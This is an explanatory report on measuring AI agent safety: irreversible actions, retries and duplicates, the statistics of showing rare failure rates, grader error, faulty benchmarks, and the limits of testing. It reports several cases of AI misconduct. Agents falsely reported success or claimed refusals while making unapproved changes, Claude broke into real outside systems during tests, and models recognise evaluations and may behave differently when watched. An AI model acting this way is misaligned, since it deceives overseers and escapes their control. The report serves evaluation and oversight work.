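Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (57%) in their least reversible class. These draft ratings may be optimistic. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 ratings with help from an AI, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools less reversible. They also found in experiments that restoring an old copy of a file can undo a change but erase a colleague's later work.

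Asking a person before every action that is hard to undo would produce too many requests. When Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, the retailer would receive nearly 16,000 requests a day. Even at a minute per request, 33 people would have to spend a full eight-hour day reviewing them, and they would probably soon start approving everything.

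Narrow permissions avoid this problem because they don't require a decision when the agent acts. If the agent has no tool that can export customer records, it can't export them, however badly it reasons. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to find permissions that a coding agent doesn't need by removing one, running the task again, and checking whether the result still passes. The method tests each permission separately, so it may not find the smallest workable set. For example, the task might still pass when either of two permissions is removed but fail when both are. A failed run also doesn't prove that a permission is necessary, since the agent might have failed anyway.

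A ban on a whole category of actions also requires software that can recognise the category. Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, and deliberately included ambiguous ones in the test set. A ban based on the model's labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have covered and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Removing a specific tool is more reliable than having a model identify every tool of that kind.

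### Checking before a retry

An agent that gets no reply to a refund request can't tell whether the payment went through, so a retry may pay the customer twice. In *UndoBench* (2026), blind retries duplicated the effect in 53% of trials, including all 400 trials of workflows that had no protection against repeats, but never in a database workflow that rejected duplicate entries.

A simple remedy is to check whether an action has already taken effect before trying it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this in a simulator with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts. Each percentage below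 is the share of 25 runs in which the agent duplicated an action.

| Level of faults | Account: retry at once | Account: check first | Invoice: retry at once | Invoice: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, checking first also raised the success rate on the account task from 64% to 100%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking. In a separate test, checking was more useful than retrying. Agents that checked but never retried did at least as well as those that checked and then retried, with duplicates in about 20% of runs for the first group and about 28% for the second, compared with 42% for the baseline.

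Checking can't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still in progress. For example, an agent might find no refund and send another, and then the first one goes through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. In Li's simulations, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated an action in 56% of cases when the request was still in progress, compared with only 0.5% when the confirmation was lost but a check could reveal the result.

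The more dependable solution is an *idempotency key*, a label the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out at most one request per key, so a delayed first request and its retry produce only one refund. When Li made every service accept these keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained duplicates, so operators have to check their own records for them.

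Retries can cause harms other than duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write code to carry out several actions at once, mostly in a simulated shopping app. When the code crashed after some actions had already taken effect, the agent's attempt to recover caused lasting harm in an estimated 24.6% of cases (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Many of the agents used older models, and the rate was lower for the newer group. About two-thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample repeated an action. The others deleted data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering a product nobody had requested.

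Blocking every request that matched an earlier one would have stopped all the harmful actions in only 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have blocked actions that the task required in 30 of the runs studied. An older alternative, which Trofimov and Novikov mention but did not test, is to hold back all of a program's changes until the whole program succeeds. If the retailer's agent crashed between refunding a customer and cancelling the order, neither change would take effect, and the agent could safely start again.

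## How much evidence does it take to show that a target is met?

Suppose the retailer tests a new version of its agent on 1,000 interactions and finds no violations. The true violation rate may still be well above zero, because an agent that fails rarely will often get through a short test by luck. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

If the agent breaks a rule with probability *p* in each interaction, and the interactions are independent, the chance of *n* clean interactions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a good result would have only a 5% chance:

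(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the 3/*n* approximation the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 interactions without a violation, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. The exact formula is better for short tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives upper limits of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% from the rule of three.

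| Target | Clean interactions needed | Time at 10,000 interactions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (minor errors) | 149 | 21 minutes |
| 0.2% (wrong refunds) | 1,497 | 3.6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 days |
| 1 in 500,000 (data leaks) | About 1.5 million | 150 days |

An agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the target would still pass 5% of the time. The 95% is the chance that the test rejects such an agent, not the chance that a passing agent meets the target. Agents with much higher failure rates can pass shorter tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for sets of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of a perfect score on a set of 520, the size of a widely used public test.

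An agent that meets the target can still fail the test. An agent with half the permitted failure rate would complete the full number of interactions without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so 74% of the time. An operator who requires a test with no failures therefore needs an agent whose failure rate is well below the target.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

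Many agent benchmarks have about 50 tasks and run each one five times. If all 250 runs are clean, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate. This assumes the runs are independent, but five runs of the same task are not, because an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again.

A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task.

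| Correlation between runs of a task | Equivalent independent runs | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | 135 | 2.2% |
| 0.48 | 86 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

The two middle correlations come from real agents. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured a correlation of 0.21 for whether a run caused damage and cites 0.48 for scores on ClawsBench, a set of office tasks. Kaur warns that the correction is only rough and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. For a correlation of 0.21, one such model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of 1.7% instead of 2.2%.

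Repeating the same tasks can't show what an agent would do on a new one, but it helps find failures that happen only some of the time. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT departments, for a total of 2,128 runs, and checked the database after each run for damage, meaning irreversible changes outside the task. No model caused damage in every run of any task. For the four models used to develop the test, a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on tasks where the model sometimes caused it.

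The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of that task's 32 runs. A tester would need to run that task about 18 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermittent damage, so they don't show how common such damage is in ordinary work.

Developers don't always publish enough information to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reviewed several companies' near-zero results. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted whole tasks, each with 30 attempts. Neither count can be used as the number of independent trials. A "0%" with no denominator is even less informative, since a company that rounds to whole percentages could report 0% after 4 failures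 in 1,000.

Kaur also cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that 4 prompts had produced at least one answer worse than a fixed refusal. Readers can estimate the failure rate per prompt from this, but not per answer, because the company didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were worse than the refusal.

### After the first failure

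One failure doesn't prove that an agent misses its target, but it makes the test longer. The upper limit is now the value of *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. For a target of 1 in 10,000:

| Failures seen | Interactions needed | Observed rate as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0% |
| 1 | About 47,400 | 21% |
| 2 | About 63,000 | 32% |
| 5 | About 105,000 | 48% |
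| 10 | About 170,000 | 59% |

A longer test is fairer to a good agent because the agent can sometimes fail and still pass the test. But the number of interactions needed grows without limit as the observed failure rate approaches the target. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control policies, suggests starting with a small test and adding trials only if the early results leave a realistic chance of showing that the target is met.

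That saves effort, but the tester has to set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose the retailer plans for 29,956 interactions, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that chance. The sequential test for voting machines avoids this problem because its pass and fail boundaries account for checking after every reading.

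Showing that an agent misses its target is often much quicker than showing that it meets it. The current agent pays 40 wrong refunds in a day of 10,000 interactions, a rate of 0.4% against a target of 0.2%. If the failures are independent, the true rate is almost certainly above 0.28%, so one day is enough to show that the agent misses its target. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. An agent that must succeed in 85% of runs gets this verdict if, after 50 runs, its plausible success rates range from 78.9% to above 85%. The operator then has to run more tests or decide without conclusive evidence.

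### When the grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that someone counts the failures correctly. In practice, a language model often does the grading. Suppose the retailer's agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of interactions, and the grader catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of good interactions. In a day, it would report:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 interactions with a violation | 9 | 1 |
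| 9,990 good interactions | 100 | 9,890 |

The reported rate is 109 in 10,000, or about 1.1%, 11 times the true rate. Almost all of it is grading error. Even if the agent never broke a rule, the reported rate would still be 1.0%.

The retailer could correct the reported rate as it would an alarm count, by subtracting the false-flag rate and dividing by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. With the right inputs this returns 0.1%, but the result depends on small differences between numbers that the retailer can only estimate:

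| False-flag rate the retailer assumes | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

People would have to check about 150,000 good interactions by hand to measure the false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points. Even if the retailer knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in a day's flags would typically move the corrected rate by about 0.12 points, which is more than the true failure rate. The correction is therefore nearly useless when failures are rare, though it helps when they are common, such as in 10% of runs.

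It makes more sense for people to review the 109 flagged interactions, which would identify the nine real violations. They would also have to check unflagged interactions for violations the grader missed. If they checked 1,000 and found none, the rule of three would still put the upper limit on the rate of missed violations at 0.3%, or about 30 a day. A cheap grader can therefore find failures, but it can't show by itself that few remain.

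A grader can also miss one kind of failure almost every time. In 12 of 16 runs of one of Khurdi's tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that needed a committee's approval while declaring that it had refused. A grader that relied on the agent's account would have counted each of those runs as a safe refusal. Three other models caused damage in 20 runs of the same task, and the original benchmark's checks scored 18 of those runs as successes because they covered only a few fields of the database. Khurdi's method compares the whole database before and after a run, which is better wherever an agent's actions leave a record.

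### Faulty test tasks

The test can be wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed the airline tasks in τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. In one task, a customer complained about a delayed flight but didn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allowed compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

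Other tasks accepted only one of several valid solutions, and 31 of the 50 left out details the agent needed, such as which of two credit cards to use. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, filled in the missing details and tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Success on the original tasks | Success on the corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
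| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first, and its apparent failure rate fell from 55% to 21%. An operator who chose a model using the original scores would have picked the wrong one.

Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 τ-bench tasks with known faults, so their results cover only the other 26. The best score on all 50 tasks was 58.8%, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. The university's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent that solved 83.1% on the remaining 26. Measured safety also improved for almost every agent.

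Even when someone looks, a fault in one task out of 1,000 is harder to notice than faults in nearly half the tasks, but it could make an agent appear to miss a 0.1% target however well it behaved. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, observe that few people assess the quality of benchmarks. They had language models rate how consistent the tasks in τ³-bench, a later, corrected version, were with their own policies and descriptions. The airline tasks averaged only 3.5 to 5.3 out of 10, partly because they often specify just the final outcome.

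### What testing cannot show

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, when software began to control aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

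Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Developers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix faults, but showing such low rates this way still takes too much testing or too much trust in the trend. They can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, then multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate how often all of them fail together. This works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often they fail together at such low rates would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

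The same difficulty affects an agent with an automatic check. Suppose the retailer's agent tries to leak data in 1 in 10,000 interactions, and a check needs to stop 98% of those attempts to meet the target of 1 in 500,000. Showing that the check misses no more than 2% takes 149 attempts without a miss. At one attempt per 10,000 interactions, collecting 149 real attempts takes about 1.5 million interactions, about as many as testing for leaks directly would take. The retailer could plant artificial attempts instead, but the result would be valid only if the check catches artificial and real attempts at the same rate.

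In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what a period of perfect operation should lead someone to expect. If that person begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after *t* hours without a failure the chance of getting through another *s* hours is

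*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* = *t*, that probability is one half. A million clean interactions therefore justify only even odds that the next million will be clean. A person can be more confident than that only by starting out more confident, which requires other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources of such evidence, including a careful development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They thought all of these could help, but none could make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. For example, a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

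Both papers argue that testing cannot show in advance that software is extremely reliable, though they don't deny that such software can exist. Modest targets can still be tested, and engineers can design a system so that its software only needs to be modestly reliable, for instance by adding a simple backup that works differently. The retailer could show by testing that wrong refunds are below 0.2%. For leaks, it would do better to remove the agent's ability to export records than to try to show that the agent almost never misuses it.

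The lowest failure rate that testing can usefully check depends on how many tests an operator can run. Kaur compares the possibility that a model has some unacceptable failure rate with the possibility that it has half that rate, and asks when a test with no failures would at least halve the odds of the higher rate. With 100,000 independent trials, a test can't do this for unacceptable rates below about 1 in 72,000. The retailer's target for leaks is seven times stricter than that.

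### Ways to learn more from fewer tests

Evaluators could forecast rare failures with a method from Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the test queries most likely to trigger them. Across a range of test sizes, 72% of the method's forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates create false confidence, and the method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

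The forecasts never went more than a thousand times beyond the test set, and most of them took unusually little computation. A single pass through the model gives the probability of producing a fixed piece of text, but estimating an agent's failure rate requires it to attempt a whole task repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs. A factor of ten also separates one leak every 50 days, which would meet the retailer's target, from one every five days.

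Another approach is to concentrate the tests on risky cases and scale the result to live traffic. Customers ask for a refund to a different card in 2% of the retailer's interactions. To keep violations of the card rule below 1 in 10,000 interactions overall, the agent must break it in fewer than 0.5% of those requests. Showing that takes 598 requests without a violation, instead of 29,956 ordinary interactions.

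This saving is possible because the agent can break the card rule only when someone asks for such a refund. It doesn't apply to failures that could happen in any interaction, such as leaks, because the other 98% of interactions would need their own test. The test requests must also resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test requests resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. That comparison covers ordinary use, not deliberate attacks, which the test requests might resemble more.

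Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of cases. Suppose a team of testers can make an unsafe agent misbehave in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. If a campaign finds nothing, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much when the choice is between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the testers make 100 attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The retailer could check the 90% figure by giving the team a version of the agent with a known weakness, though few developers publish such a check.

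The third option is to release the agent gradually and count its failures in live use. If the retailer began with 1,000 interactions a day and found no wrong refunds, it could show within two days that the rate was below 0.2%. If the true rate were 2%, the retailer would lose about $4,000 to wrong refunds in those two days and could then withdraw the agent. Live use also removes any doubt about whether the cases are realistic.

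A gradual release needs just as many interactions as a test, though, and its failures affect real customers. If the agent leaked data in 1 in 50,000 interactions, ten times the target rate, the retailer would have a 95% chance of at least one leak within 15 days at full volume. The leak would provide useful evidence, but it would cost $50,000 and expose a customer's data.

Failure counts from live use also depend on someone noticing the failures. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review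 the 9.2 million flagged records. This review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because most of the recorded runs probably could not have reached an outside system.

### Agents that suspect a test

The rule of three relies on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in real use, but recent models can often detect that they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

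A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but if it does, more tests of the same kind won't help much. In the worst case, an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, only the other 20% are informative. The 29,956 clean runs that seemed to establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would then count as about 6,000, which would only establish a rate below about 1 in 2,000.

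Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Its judge model found such cases in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, so readers can't correct the results for this effect.

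An agent that believes it is being tested may behave more carefully, but it may also be more reckless if it thinks nothing is real. In the four break-ins, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access. An operator can't correct for this by discarding runs in which the agent mentions a test, because an agent may recognize a test without saying so. IAPS notes that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor.

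Tests built from real conversations should give agents fewer clues that they are being tested, and counting failures in live use avoids the artificial setting. But live counts require good monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

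### Updates and changing use

Evidence about one version of an agent applies only partly to the next, and new instructions or tools can matter as much as a new model. If the retailer changes its model every 30 days and restarts the count each time, it will never have more than 300,000 interactions with one version. Even with no leaks, it could show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000, which is five times its target.

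The retailer can still use what it has learned about the old version by running both versions on the same tasks and looking at those where the results differ. If only the new version broke a rule in 12 of those tasks, and only the old one did in 2, the new version is probably worse, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time. If failures are very rare, the results may not differ on any task, and the retailer would learn little from the comparison.

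Customers change as well. Three months without failures before a holiday sale are weak evidence that the agent will resist a trick that fraudsters invent during the sale, and adding those months to the count would hide the new failures. If 100 fraudsters used a trick that worked half the time, the 50 improper refunds would be 0.5% of that day's interactions but less than 0.006% of the last 90 days'. The retailer should therefore keep a separate count for each new kind of request, starting from zero.
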